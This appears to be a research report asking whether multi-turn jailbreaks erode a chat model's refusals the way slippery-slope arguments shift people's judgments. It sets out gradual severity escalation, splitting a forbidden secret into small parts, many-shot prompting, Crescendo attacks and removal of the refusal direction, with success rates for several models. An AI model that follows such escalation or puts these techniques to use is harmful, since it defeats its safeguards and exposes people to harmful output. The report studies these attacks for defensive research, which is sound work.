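Corner, Hahn and Oaksford tested whether putting one item in a category makes people more likely to add a similar one. They gave 60 psychology students a fictitious dispute over protected land in Finland. A site qualified for protection if it had an "unusually high number" of large animal species. The students learned that sites with 224 and 259 species had qualified, while sites with 114 and 149 had not. The dispute also involved another site, which had 194 species for half of the students and 218 for the other half.

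Thirty of the students read that this extra site had qualified too, and then decided whether a new site with 179 species should qualify. Eleven of the 15 who had read about an extra site with 194 species said it should, but none of the 15 whose extra site had 218 species did. The other 30 students, who did not read that the extra site had qualified, rated a slippery slope argument warning that protecting it would lead to protection for the new site. They found the argument more convincing when the extra site had 194 species (an average rating of 4) than when it had 218 (2.6).

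Students would show the same pattern of decisions if they simply copied the verdict on the known site with the closest species count. The new site differs by 15 species from the site with 194, by 30 from the rejected site with 149, and by 39 from the site with 218, so this rule would lead the first group to accept it and the second to reject it.

The rule also predicts where a longer series would end. The boundary lies halfway between the lowest accepted site and the highest rejected one, so accepting the site with 179 species moves it down from 171.5 to 164. Accepting a site with 164 would move it to 156.5. If each later site lies exactly on the current boundary, each further step is half the size of the last, and the boundary never falls below 149, the number of species at the highest rejected site. Under this rule, a clear refusal that people remember limits how far the boundary can fall.

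In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011), the same researchers found that when the two ends of a slope are more similar, people are more likely to put them in one category and then find the slippery slope argument stronger. Taking the first step can raise people's estimates of the bad outcome only modestly. In *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, Haigh, Wood and Stewart asked 45 students to rate 24 such arguments. On average, the students gave the bad outcome a probability of 0.18, and 0.25 if the first step went ahead. These ratings measure people's expectations of a slide and don't show how far they would slide themselves.

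The Finnish experiment is more direct, but it covers only one step, and someone else had made the earlier decisions. The students also had no exact standard, so it made sense to learn from past cases what "unusually high" meant. A chat model with a vague instruction might use its earlier answers in the same way, though it has less reason to if its training has already given it a firm standard.

### Order effects in naming colours

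A series of coloured squares can test whether small steps carry people along. If they do, someone who watches the squares change gradually from green to blue should call more of them green than someone who starts at the blue end. Psychologists call this hysteresis. Raffman's account of the switch predicts that people who have just changed to "blue" and then go back will apply the new word to squares they had called green a moment earlier. In *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color*, she argues that if people's use of colour words depends on the order in which they see the colours, colours may not be objective properties of things.

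Paul Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and David Ripley looked for the lag in two studies, reported in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013). Participants classified squares near the border between green and blue or between yellow and orange. They showed the opposite of hysteresis, giving up the first colour word early, as if the squares they had already seen made the next one look more different. This happened both when they chose between two colour names and when they said yes or no to a single name.

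This counts against the idea that people generally fail to notice a gradual change in category. The participants already knew what "green" meant, whereas the students judging Finnish land had to work out an unfamiliar standard from examples. That may explain why an earlier case drew the next one into the category in one experiment and pushed it out in the other. Also, nobody in the colour studies was trying to get a particular answer, and nothing was at stake in calling a square blue.

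### A toy model of a moving limit

The following toy model is this report's own. It is meant to make the differences between the mechanisms exact, and no one has fitted it to data. Each request has a severity from 0 to 10. The chat model grants everything up to a limit c, which starts at 3, and after each grant the limit becomes

c = 3 + k × (severity just granted).

The number k measures how strongly a grant affects the next decision. If a user always asks for exactly as much as the current limit allows, the limit changes as follows.

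| k | Start | After 1 grant | After 2 grants | After 3 grants | After 4 grants | Limiting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 2.06 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.50 | 5.25 | 5.63 | 5.81 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5.40 | 7.32 | 8.86 | 10.08 | 15 (off the scale) |

The limit stops moving when c = 3 + kc, which gives c = 3/(1 − k). With k = 0.5, it approaches 6. With k = 0.8, it passes 10 after four grants, so the user can obtain the most severe item on the scale with the fifth request. The limit can pass 10 only if k is above 0.7. At k = 0.69, it never passes 9.7, while at k = 0.71 it passes 10 after nine grants. Two chat models could therefore be almost equally sensitive to their earlier answers, yet only one would eventually grant everything.

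The row for k = 0.5 matches the rule of copying the nearest known case, because 3 + 0.5s equals (6 + s)/2, the midpoint between the last grant and a remembered refusal at severity 6. A negative k describes the early switching in the colour studies, where earlier cases made people stricter about the next one.

Rizzo and Whitman give an example that corresponds to k = 1. Their decision maker treats two cases alike if they are less than 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The first case has a value of 0.95 and clearly calls for a certain action. The next two have values of 0.9 and 0.85, and after 17 steps the decision maker takes the same action in a case with a value of 0.1, which clearly doesn't call for it. The limit stays the same distance beyond the latest case, so it never settles. If the series had started at 0.1, the decision maker would have failed to act in every case up to and including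 0.95.

Attitude change and equality both make k positive. Suppose a request has severity s and the last granted request had severity g. In attitude change, the earlier grant makes the new request look less severe, at s − kg, so a chat model with a fixed standard of 3 grants it when s − kg ≤ 3. In an equality slope, the request still looks as severe as s, but the chat model accepts kg more severity than its standard allows, to avoid an inconsistent refusal. It then grants the request when s ≤ 3 + kg, which is the same condition. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two mechanisms from a record of grants and refusals alone. They would also have to ask how severe the chat model considers the request.

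Cost lowering works with k = 0. If a secret of severity 10 can be divided into parts whose severities add up to 10, a user can ask for parts of severity 3, 3, 3 and 1. The chat model grants all four requests and never exceeds its limit.

### Evidence from language models

Few researchers have tested language models on borderline cases, and fewer still have used a full sorites series. A direct test would put the same series to a model in rising, falling and random order, and also ask about each case in a new chat. Comparing the points where the model's answer changes would show whether it switches late, switches early or is unaffected by the order. To estimate k, researchers could have the model grant requests of different severities and measure how far its limit moves after each.

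A series of small requests only works if the model registers the differences between them. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, turns vague words of degree into numerical actions. The model kept the broad differences in intensity but lost many of the finer ones. Near the limits of what was feasible, it moved between acting, hedging and doing nothing. These results come from one model and one kind of task, but they suggest that the model's boundary between complying and refusing may be vague even before anyone tries to shift it.

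*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) is the closest test of how earlier verdicts affect later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, some clear-cut and some borderline, about whether code was ready to use, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each model answered every question both alone and after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges. The answers in those exchanges were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

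The earlier answers changed the probability of a given verdict by about five percentage points on average. Temkit describes this as a pull towards the answers already in the conversation. But the paper's formula gives such a pull a positive score, and the average score is negative. The existence of a shift is therefore clearer than its direction, on which the Finnish and colour experiments differ. About 7% of the replies could not be read as a yes or a no, and the effect almost disappears under the least favourable assumption about them.

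The shift was roughly twice as large for items on which a model had given mixed answers when asked without any history, and there was almost no shift for clearly bad items. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern: perturbations reversed a model's moral verdict more often in scenarios where the model was less consistent at the start, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49 across four models.

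Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Around 1900, the mathematician Émile Borel proposed describing vague words with smooth probability curves instead of sharp steps, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In the toy model, such a curve could be

P(grant) = 1 / (1 + e^((s − c)/0.5)).

If the limit c moves from 3 to 3.5, the chance of granting a request of severity 3 rises from 50% to 73%. For a request of severity 6, it rises only from 0.2% to 0.7%. The shift is therefore much easier to detect in borderline requests, and stable verdicts on clearly bad ones are weak evidence that the limit hasn't moved.

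Temkit also found that 5 earlier exchanges had the same effect as 50. The toy model predicts a constant shift like this when the earlier items don't become gradually more extreme, and in these tests they didn't. If every grant has severity 2, the limit goes to 3 + 2k after the first one and stays there. The finding therefore doesn't rule out continued drift when requests gradually escalate.

Another of Temkit's results does not fit the toy model. Five one-sided exchanges had the same effect at the beginning of a 50-turn conversation as at the end, whereas in the toy model only the latest grant counts. If the limit depended instead on the average severity of all earlier grants, a slide would still be possible but much slower. With k = 0.8, it would take 37 grants for the limit to pass 10, compared with four in the toy model.

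## Is it the gradual order that matters, or only length and repeated tries?

In the toy model, each granted request moves the limit, so a user gets further by asking for a little more each time. But a long conversation also gives the user more tries than a single cold request, and gives the language model more text to read before it answers. Either difference could make the language model more likely to give in, even if the order of the requests had no effect.

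Suppose the film chatbot names the murderer in reply to a visitor's twelfth message. If the number of tries explains this, asking the same question in twelve new chats should work about as well. If the amount of text explains it, eleven messages about parking and popcorn should work as well as eleven about the film. If gradual escalation explains it, the visitor's questions should work less well in a random order. Only gradual escalation is a slippery slope in the strict sense, where each step makes a slightly larger one easier.

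### How far repeated tries can go

By the earlier formula for independent tries, a 5% chance per try becomes, over ten tries,

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A study that compared a single request, made with no earlier conversation, with ten turns of conversation could report a rise in the success rate from 5% to 40% even if the conversation had no effect on the model. Ten independent tries, each with a 5% chance of success, have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

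This calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to grant every request. If it instead grants half of the requests 10% of the time and never grants the other half, the average is still 5%, but ten tries succeed for only 33% of the requests. If it always grants one request in twenty and never grants the rest, extra tries add nothing. With an average of 5%, ten independent tries can succeed for at most 40% of the requests.

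Real requests differ in difficulty. If a single request has a fixed chance of success on each try, the probability that the model is still refusing falls exponentially with the number of tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fits a slower curve, a power law, to success rates over many tries on Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models, though one small Llama model did not follow it. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows how a mix of easy and hard requests can produce the slower curve. The easy ones succeed early, leaving the hard ones, so progress slows. Once only the hardest request remains, the curve becomes exponential.

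Extra tries also affect comparisons between attacks. When *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave five multi-turn attacks the same number of turns and retries and the same judge, their ranking changed substantially.

### Escalation compared with persistence

In their August 2026 survey of multi-turn attacks, Li and colleagues tested whether escalation does more than repetition. They put 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark to four models in three ways. The first was to ask directly. The second was to ask and, after each refusal, ask again in slightly different words, up to ten times. The third was to start with safe, related topics and move gradually towards the request, also within ten turns. An attempt counted as successful if GPT-4o rated any reply at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness.

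The last column of the table applies the formula for independent tries to the direct success rates. It gives the highest success rate we could expect from ten direct requests in separate chats.

| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation | Ceiling for ten separate tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
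| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Repeating a request raised the success rate by two to six percentage points over asking directly, while escalation raised it by 39 to 62. Both kinds of conversation were of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Li and colleagues conclude that organising the content of a conversation helps beyond sending more messages.

However, repeating a request within one conversation is not a neutral control, because each failed try leaves a refusal in the context. By the tenth try, the context contains nine refusals, and another is a natural continuation. Repetition may therefore have done badly partly because earlier refusals made later ones more likely.

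The last column shows that on GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, ten requests in separate chats could in principle have done about as well as escalation. They would probably have done worse, because the ceiling assumes that all the requests are equally difficult. But the experiment did not include separate chats, so it can't show how much worse, or rule out that they would have matched escalation. It does rule out the idea that any ten requests in a row would work as well.

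The escalating conversations also differed from the repeated requests in subject matter. They began with related topics, which may have made the final request look like part of a harmless discussion. That could make the model more likely to comply whether or not the topics came in a gradual order.

### Changing only the order

A second experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of order. Before each of 50 harmful requests, they asked a series of other questions from a collection labelled by severity. They tested three versions with the same number of turns: one in which the severity rose from question to question, one in which it stayed low throughout, and one that used the same range of severity levels as the first in random order.

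In the toy model, the gradual order matters. Let k = 0.8, and suppose the target has severity 9 and the earlier requests have severities 3, 5, 7 and 8. In rising order, the model grants all four, and its limit goes from 3 to 5.4, 7, 8.6 and then 9.4, so it grants the target too. Four requests of severity 3 raise the limit only to 5.4. In the order 7, 3, 8, 5, the model refuses the 7 and the 8, and the limit ends at 7. Of the 24 possible orders, only the rising one gets the target granted. If real models behave like this, the flat and shuffled versions should both do clearly worse than the rising one.

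| Model | Rising severity | Low severity throughout | Shuffled severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |

Llama-3 fits the prediction well. The rising order beat both alternatives by more than 30 percentage points, too much to put down to chance with 50 requests. None of the other six models showed such a gap. On Gemma-2-9B, the rising order beat the shuffled one by only six points, or three requests. On ChatGLM, it led the two alternatives by 8 and 14 points, or four and seven requests. Qwen2 and Mistral gave in so often under every version that the test had little room to show an effect.

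The results for the two Vicuna models are the most puzzling. A series of mild questions worked as well as a rising one, so these models did not need gradual escalation. Yet shuffling the rising series cut the success rate to about a quarter. A severe question early in the shuffled series may have drawn a refusal, which then stayed in the context and made further refusals more likely. If so, the shuffled version has the same flaw as the repeated requests, because it changes the number of refusals in the context before the target request as well as the order of the questions.

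A cleaner test would remove any refused question and its refusal from the context, and add neutral exchanges to keep the length the same. It would also give the cold request as many separate tries as the conversation has turns. The test would need newer models too, because all ten models in these two experiments first came out in 2023 or 2024, and later models may respond differently to the same conversations.

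The evidence that gradual order matters is therefore strongest for one model, where the gap is large. For the others, the experiment shows that what comes before a request matters, but not that it has to come in gradual steps.

### Hundreds of examples without any escalation

The strongest case for accumulation comes from an attack with no gradual build-up. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled a single prompt with a long series of invented exchanges, in shuffled order, in which an assistant complied with requests that the model would normally refuse. They put the real request at the end.

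On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Its strength followed a formula:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K.

The left-hand side measures how unlikely the harmful reply is, averaged over many requests. It is zero if the reply is certain. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly further examples bring it down, and K is the part that no number of examples can remove.

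For a single request with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the probability of the harmful reply after one example is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. It rises to 14% after 16 examples and 61% after 256. These values are illustrative, but they show how an attack can look useless at first and succeed later without any sudden change in the model.

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when models learned harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, from examples in a prompt. Picking up a pattern from the context is called in-context learning. It explains how a model could become more compliant without judging the request differently or wanting to be consistent, because the model is continuing a text in which the assistant answers everything.

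This result comes from accumulating examples rather than text in general. When the target request involved deception, examples about discrimination alone did not help the attack, while a mixture of other topics did. The result doesn't transfer easily to ordinary conversations. The escalating conversations in the 2026 survey lasted at most ten turns, and most of their early exchanges were harmless. In-context learning from harmful examples may contribute a little there, but it would have to work with far fewer examples than it needed on Claude 2.0 to account for most of the effect of escalation.

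In the same study, when the researchers put a few examples of refusals before a prompt with 205 harmful examples, the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. The refusals had little effect against so many examples of compliance, but they could matter much more in a ten-turn conversation that contains none.

### What has changed since 2024

Anil and colleagues had limited success training the weakness away. Training on examples of the attack with harmless replies raised C but left α almost unchanged. With α = 0.5, doubling C means an attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. This helps only until the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read, grows large enough to hold them. A warning placed before and after the prompt did better in one test, cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, though the researchers did not measure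 whether it made the model less useful.

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reported that training could flatten the curve after all. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and others containing many harmful examples followed by a proper refusal. They also tested removing the markers that identify each speaker, to make it harder for an attacker to pass off invented replies as the model's own.

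Each measure reduced the effect of additional examples, and combining them worked best. With 48 examples, the most that reliably fitted into the context window, the original model was highly vulnerable, while the fine-tuned model almost never gave an inappropriate answer. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original. Ackerman and Panickssery tested only one small model and could not try hundreds of examples, but their result still counts against the view that in-context learning must eventually overcome any refusal training.

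### Length with nothing relevant in it

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, claim that the length of the context matters more than its content. They put 50 clearly harmful requests to Llama and Qwen models after contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, as did a single exchange repeated many times and even meaningless filler text. Unlike Anil and colleagues, they found no clear advantage in mixing topics.

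Two details of the study limit this claim, so we can't assume that the film chatbot would reveal the murderer after a long enough conversation about popcorn. The effect appeared mainly when the prompt also contained a malicious instruction, and with a safe instruction the models mostly resisted. Length may therefore weaken a model's resistance to an attack already in the prompt, rather than wear down refusals by itself. As length increased, success also rose, fell and rose again towards the maximum, which doesn't fit a simple account in which refusals wear out.

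Training may have created part of this weakness. Before chat training, one Llama model gave in more often after harmful examples but stayed robust after harmless ones. Chat training made it more resistant to the harmful examples, but it then gave in more often after harmless ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that harmless exchanges put a model into a general habit of answering. If they are right, even their filler is not quite neutral when it is written as questions and answers.

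Evidence from shorter conversations suggests that length is not what matters. Temkit found that 5 earlier exchanges shifted verdicts as much as 50 did. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that authorise payments, compares single-turn and multi-turn attempts to obtain improper payments. In one category, 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. In the other six categories combined, 9 of 36,020 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 18 of 34,253 multi-turn attempts. Almost the entire multi-turn advantage came from one technique, but an average over all attempts would have made it look like a general effect of conversation.

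### Conversations make models less reliable at harmless tasks too

Some erosion may have nothing to do with safety. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models ordinary tasks, such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. The models received the complete instruction at once in one version, while in another a simulated user revealed it in pieces, at most one per turn. For example, the user might first ask how long a boy needs to make enough snowballs, then say in later messages how many he wants, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

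Laban and colleagues found that average performance fell by 39% when the instruction came in pieces over several messages. When they put the same pieces in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did not explain the drop. They ran each task ten times and found that the 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew by 112%. The models could still do the tasks, but their results varied much more from one conversation to the next.

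Greater variation in the harmfulness of a model's replies would help an attacker even if the average stayed the same. Suppose a judge scores replies for harmfulness and counts scores of at least 4 as successes. If the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, about 0.6% of replies succeed. Doubling the standard deviation raises this to about 11%, and the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries rises from 6% to 67%. This increase would not depend on persuading the model or on the order of the requests.

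That explanation is possible but not established, because the study's tasks were harmless and required combining information from several messages, a skill that refusing a harmful request doesn't require. The models often guessed at missing details early and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers. A model that misreads the purpose of a conversation at the second turn might similarly rely too heavily on that misreading, but the study did not test this.

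The results also don't suggest that performance wears away gradually. In a smaller test with two models, splitting the instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem, and using as many as eight made little further difference. *FronTalk* (2026), which tests models on building websites through conversation, also gives reason to doubt that length is the main cause. Reducing the amount of text that Claude 4 Sonnet handled raised one of its multi-turn scores from 42.0 to 47.8, still far below its single-turn score of 76.1.

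Newer models have not consistently overcome the problem. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real conversations in which patients asked follow-up questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, though some of that fall may be because the later questions were harder. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants use evidence from a user's history. GPT-5's performance barely changed as the state of the conversation changed, while several open models got much worse.

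The model's own replies may help explain what the earlier turns do. Laban and colleagues left those replies out when they combined the user's messages from harmless tasks into one, and performance largely recovered. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted whole jailbreak conversations into one message, they kept the replies, and the attacks generally still worked. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason for the next experiments to vary the content of the earlier replies rather than the number of turns.

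## Do earlier turns change how the model judges a request?

The attitude-altering slope predicts that a chat model will judge the same request differently after a conversation than it would without one. A model's changed attitude cannot outlast the conversation, as a person's can, because the model's weights stay fixed. The model can only compute its "attitude" from the context each time it replies.

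"Attitude" here means the model's internal assessment of how harmful a request is, which affects whether it answers or refuses. This assessment can vary with context even though the model itself does not change. Some of this variation is desirable. "How does he die?" is a request for a spoiler in a chat about a new film, but a history question in a chat about Julius Caesar. Attitude change erodes refusals when earlier turns lead the model to judge a request less harmful without making the request less harmful.

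### Context as evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a formal account of how this could happen. It treats the text in the context as evidence about hidden concepts, such as which persona the model should adopt, and assumes that the model updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose the film chatbot's context fits two readings: the visitor is a critic (C) or is fishing for a spoiler (S). Then

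P(C | text) / P(S | text) = [P(C) / P(S)] × [P(text | C) / P(text | S)].

If "critic" starts at 10% and each message is twice as likely to come from a critic, the probability rises to 47% after three messages, 88% after six and 99.8% after twelve. The curve is S-shaped, so steady evidence can produce a fairly sudden switch. The paper reports curves of this shape in five tests in which examples in the prompt changed a model's persona. The formula only requires the messages to fit the innocent reading better than the other one, so they don't have to escalate.

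### Reading a model's internal states

A model processes each token in successive stages called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3-8B). These numbers depend on the token and on everything before it, including earlier turns.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these lists. They run the model on texts already labelled harmful or harmless, record the numbers, and train the probe to predict the labels. A simpler method uses a direction. If h is the list of numbers at a chosen token, the harm direction is

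v = (average h for harmful prompts) − (average h for harmless prompts).

Researchers score a new prompt by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding the results. For example, if there were only two numbers per token and the two averages were (4, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (3, 0), and only the first number in h would affect the score.

Researchers can also test whether a direction influences behaviour or merely accompanies it by adding it to the model's internal numbers, or removing it, while the model runs. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did this with 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each model, they found one direction whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions. Adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones.

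### Harm and refusal are separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model represents its judgement of harm separately from the refusal direction. They compared the model's internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. When the model failed to refuse a harmful instruction, its state at the end of the instruction still resembled its state for harmful instructions it refused, but by the end of the formatting tokens it resembled its state for harmless instructions it accepted.

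Zhao and colleagues then added a question to each prompt, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. For harmless prompts, pushing the model's internal state in the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it in the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same kind of push makes models refuse harmless instructions.

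In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that a model answering "No" has not refused. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction seems mostly to carry the signal for producing refusal words, which may be shallower than a general concept of declining. The objection affects how to interpret the refusal direction, but the harm direction still changed the model's answer about harm.

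A model can therefore comply with a harmful request because its harm signal is low, or because its refusal signal is weak despite a high harm signal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns when it tested three kinds of disguised request on Llama-3.1-8B. The table describes requests that succeeded.

| Disguise | Harm signal after reading the request | Refusal signal after reading the request | Harm signal while answering |
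|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The last column suggests that a model can detect harm in its own answer after missing it in the request, but the signal usually comes too late to stop the answer. The second row is puzzling because those requests succeeded even though the refusal signal was present. Evidently, the two signals don't determine the model's behaviour by themselves.

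A "harm" score may not always measure harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined 75 training runs and found that the last token of the instruction explained the harm scores in 71 of them. If harmful and harmless examples tend to end differently, a direction can pick up the ending instead of the meaning. After the researchers removed that token's effect, the scores still agreed fairly well between models trained on the same data recipe, with an average correlation of 0.74 in most recipes, so the scores also reflected something besides the ending.

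### The same answer with more of the conversation before it

Bullwinkel and colleagues used probes to study Crescendo, the gradual attack described earlier. They tested Llama-3-8B and a version protected by circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful text. Both models refused the study's ten harmful requests when asked directly.

An automated attacker then made 20 attempts at each request. Its attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the hardened one. In earlier tests, circuit breakers had cut the success rate of single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. The effect varied greatly by request. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for one request but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another.

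The gap between 3.8% and 54.2% overstates what conversation adds. Each automated attack could use up to ten turns and withdraw up to ten failed messages, which allows about 20 tries. By the formula for independent tries,

1 − (1 − 0.038)²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

Repeated tries probably don't explain the whole difference in success rates, since many Crescendo messages only set up later requests and some requests are harder than others. The studies also used different requests and judges. But repeated tries could still explain all of it, so the success rates alone can't show that earlier turns changed the model's assessment of a request.

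The probe experiment avoids this problem because it holds the final answer fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one probe per model on single-turn prompt-answer pairs, 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless. The probes classified test tokens with 99.7% accuracy for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one. The researchers then took five Crescendo conversations that they had conducted by hand because the automated judge did not always agree with their definition of success. They gave each model the final answer preceded by only the last user message, then by the last two turns, and so on back to the start of the conversation.

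As the researchers included more of the conversation, the probes classified fewer tokens of the final answer as harmful. The answer was identical each time, so the earlier text must have caused the change. The sharpest drop often came from adding just one earlier exchange. One of the five conversations was an exception, perhaps because its subject was unlike the harmful examples in the training data.

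The pasted conversations described earlier had almost the same scores as the originals, so the labels marking the model's earlier replies had little effect. Hiding the content of those replies from the final answer raised the share of harmful tokens in some conversations but barely changed it in others. Replacing the history with the direct request consistently raised that share by a large amount. The user's own wording therefore seems to matter at least as much as the model's replies in these conversations.

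Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that because each Crescendo message lacks explicit harmful content, the model's internal states stay in a "benign" region. By the last turn, the context contains everything needed for a harmful answer, but these states still resemble those for harmless text. This explanation fits the early drop better than slow wear does. If one previous exchange is enough to make an answer look harmless, the remaining steps may serve mainly to reach the subject without naming it.

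### Other reasons for a falling score

The probes learned to distinguish two collections of text that differed in harmfulness, but perhaps also in subject and style. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have tracked a difference other than harmfulness. The 99.9% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because circuit-breaker training had already separated the hardened model's internal states for the two collections.

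A probe's score could also fall simply because multi-turn text does not resemble the single-turn text it was trained on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks generalised poorly to long inputs when trained on short ones. New designs helped with length but did not fully solve the problem of multi-turn conversations. Length is unlikely to explain all of Bullwinkel and colleagues' result, since a single extra exchange often had the largest effect. A useful control would put an equally long harmless exchange on another subject before the same answer.

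Even an accurate probe can change its meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions together with each possible answer. They found a direction that separated true answers from false ones and measured the separation with a margin:

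margin = Σ [score(true answer) − score(false answer)].

A question adds 3 to the margin if its true answer scores 2 and its false answer scores −1, and subtracts 3 if those scores are swapped. A short exchange announcing "opposite day", with two reversed answers as examples, turned the margin negative. The margin also turned negative for a direction that separated ethical answers from unethical ones. Three turns are unlikely to have changed the model's ethics, so the direction probably tracked which answer the conversation called for, which is usually the true or ethical one.

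Lampinen and colleagues then trained a truth direction that stayed correct on opposite day, but it still reversed during two conversations in which a model made strange claims about its own consciousness or spiritual powers. It reversed only for questions related to the conversation, while basic science questions kept roughly their original scores. Replaying a script written by another model had about the same effect as a conversation with Gemma itself, but a science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

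These results support the idea that the model's attitude depends on context, because the changes were large and specific to the subject. They also make a fixed probe harder to trust as a measure of that attitude. When the probe's harm score falls during a conversation, the model may be treating the answer as less harmful, or the activations used to compute the score may have come to represent something else.

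### Did the harm register and then lose its force?

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, conclude that the attacks they tested don't succeed by hiding harm from the model, which is nearly the opposite of Bullwinkel and colleagues' conclusion. They ran three kinds of multi-turn attack on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They read the models' internal states at the end of the user's messages rather than during the final answer. The harm signal became easier to detect as the attacks went on. It was only weakly aligned with a signal that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, which they used as a stand-in for refusal.

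Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A value of 50% means the scores don't help separate the two groups, and 100% means they separate them perfectly. But AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, not on how high they are. Suppose a direct request has a harm score of 8, every attack ends with a score of 4, every harmless conversation scores 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. The AUROC is 100%, yet the model refuses none of the attacks. So the harm signal in a long attack can be easy to detect but much weaker than in a direct request.

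The two studies may therefore be compatible, though they disagree about pasted conversations. Husieva and Alvarez found that pasting everything into one message generally made the harm signal harder to detect. They measured the signal in the user's text, whose format had changed, while Bullwinkel and colleagues measured it in an unchanged answer. Later messages in an attack may also be more explicit. Husieva and Alvarez stress that their results are correlations, and neither study altered the harm signal during a conversation to see whether the model would start refusing again.

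That experiment would help to separate two explanations that tend to be grouped together as "erosion". The model may detect the harm but be less inclined to refuse because of the conversation, or it may not detect the harm at all. If the film visitor's last message is "And the fifth suspect?", the message doesn't explicitly request the ending. A chatbot that answers may still be applying its original standard, but to a message that doesn't look like a violation.

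A simple test would be to end the conversation with the original direct request. If the chatbot refuses it, the visitor succeeded through indirect wording and the chatbot's standard is intact. If it answers, the earlier turns have changed either how it judges the request or how willing it is to refuse. The severity experiment by Li and colleagues comes close to this test. Llama-3 granted more requests after questions of rising severity than after mild ones, and indirect wording can't explain the difference because the final requests were the same. But the experiment measured only the replies, so it doesn't show whether the model judged the requests less harmful or became less willing to refuse them.

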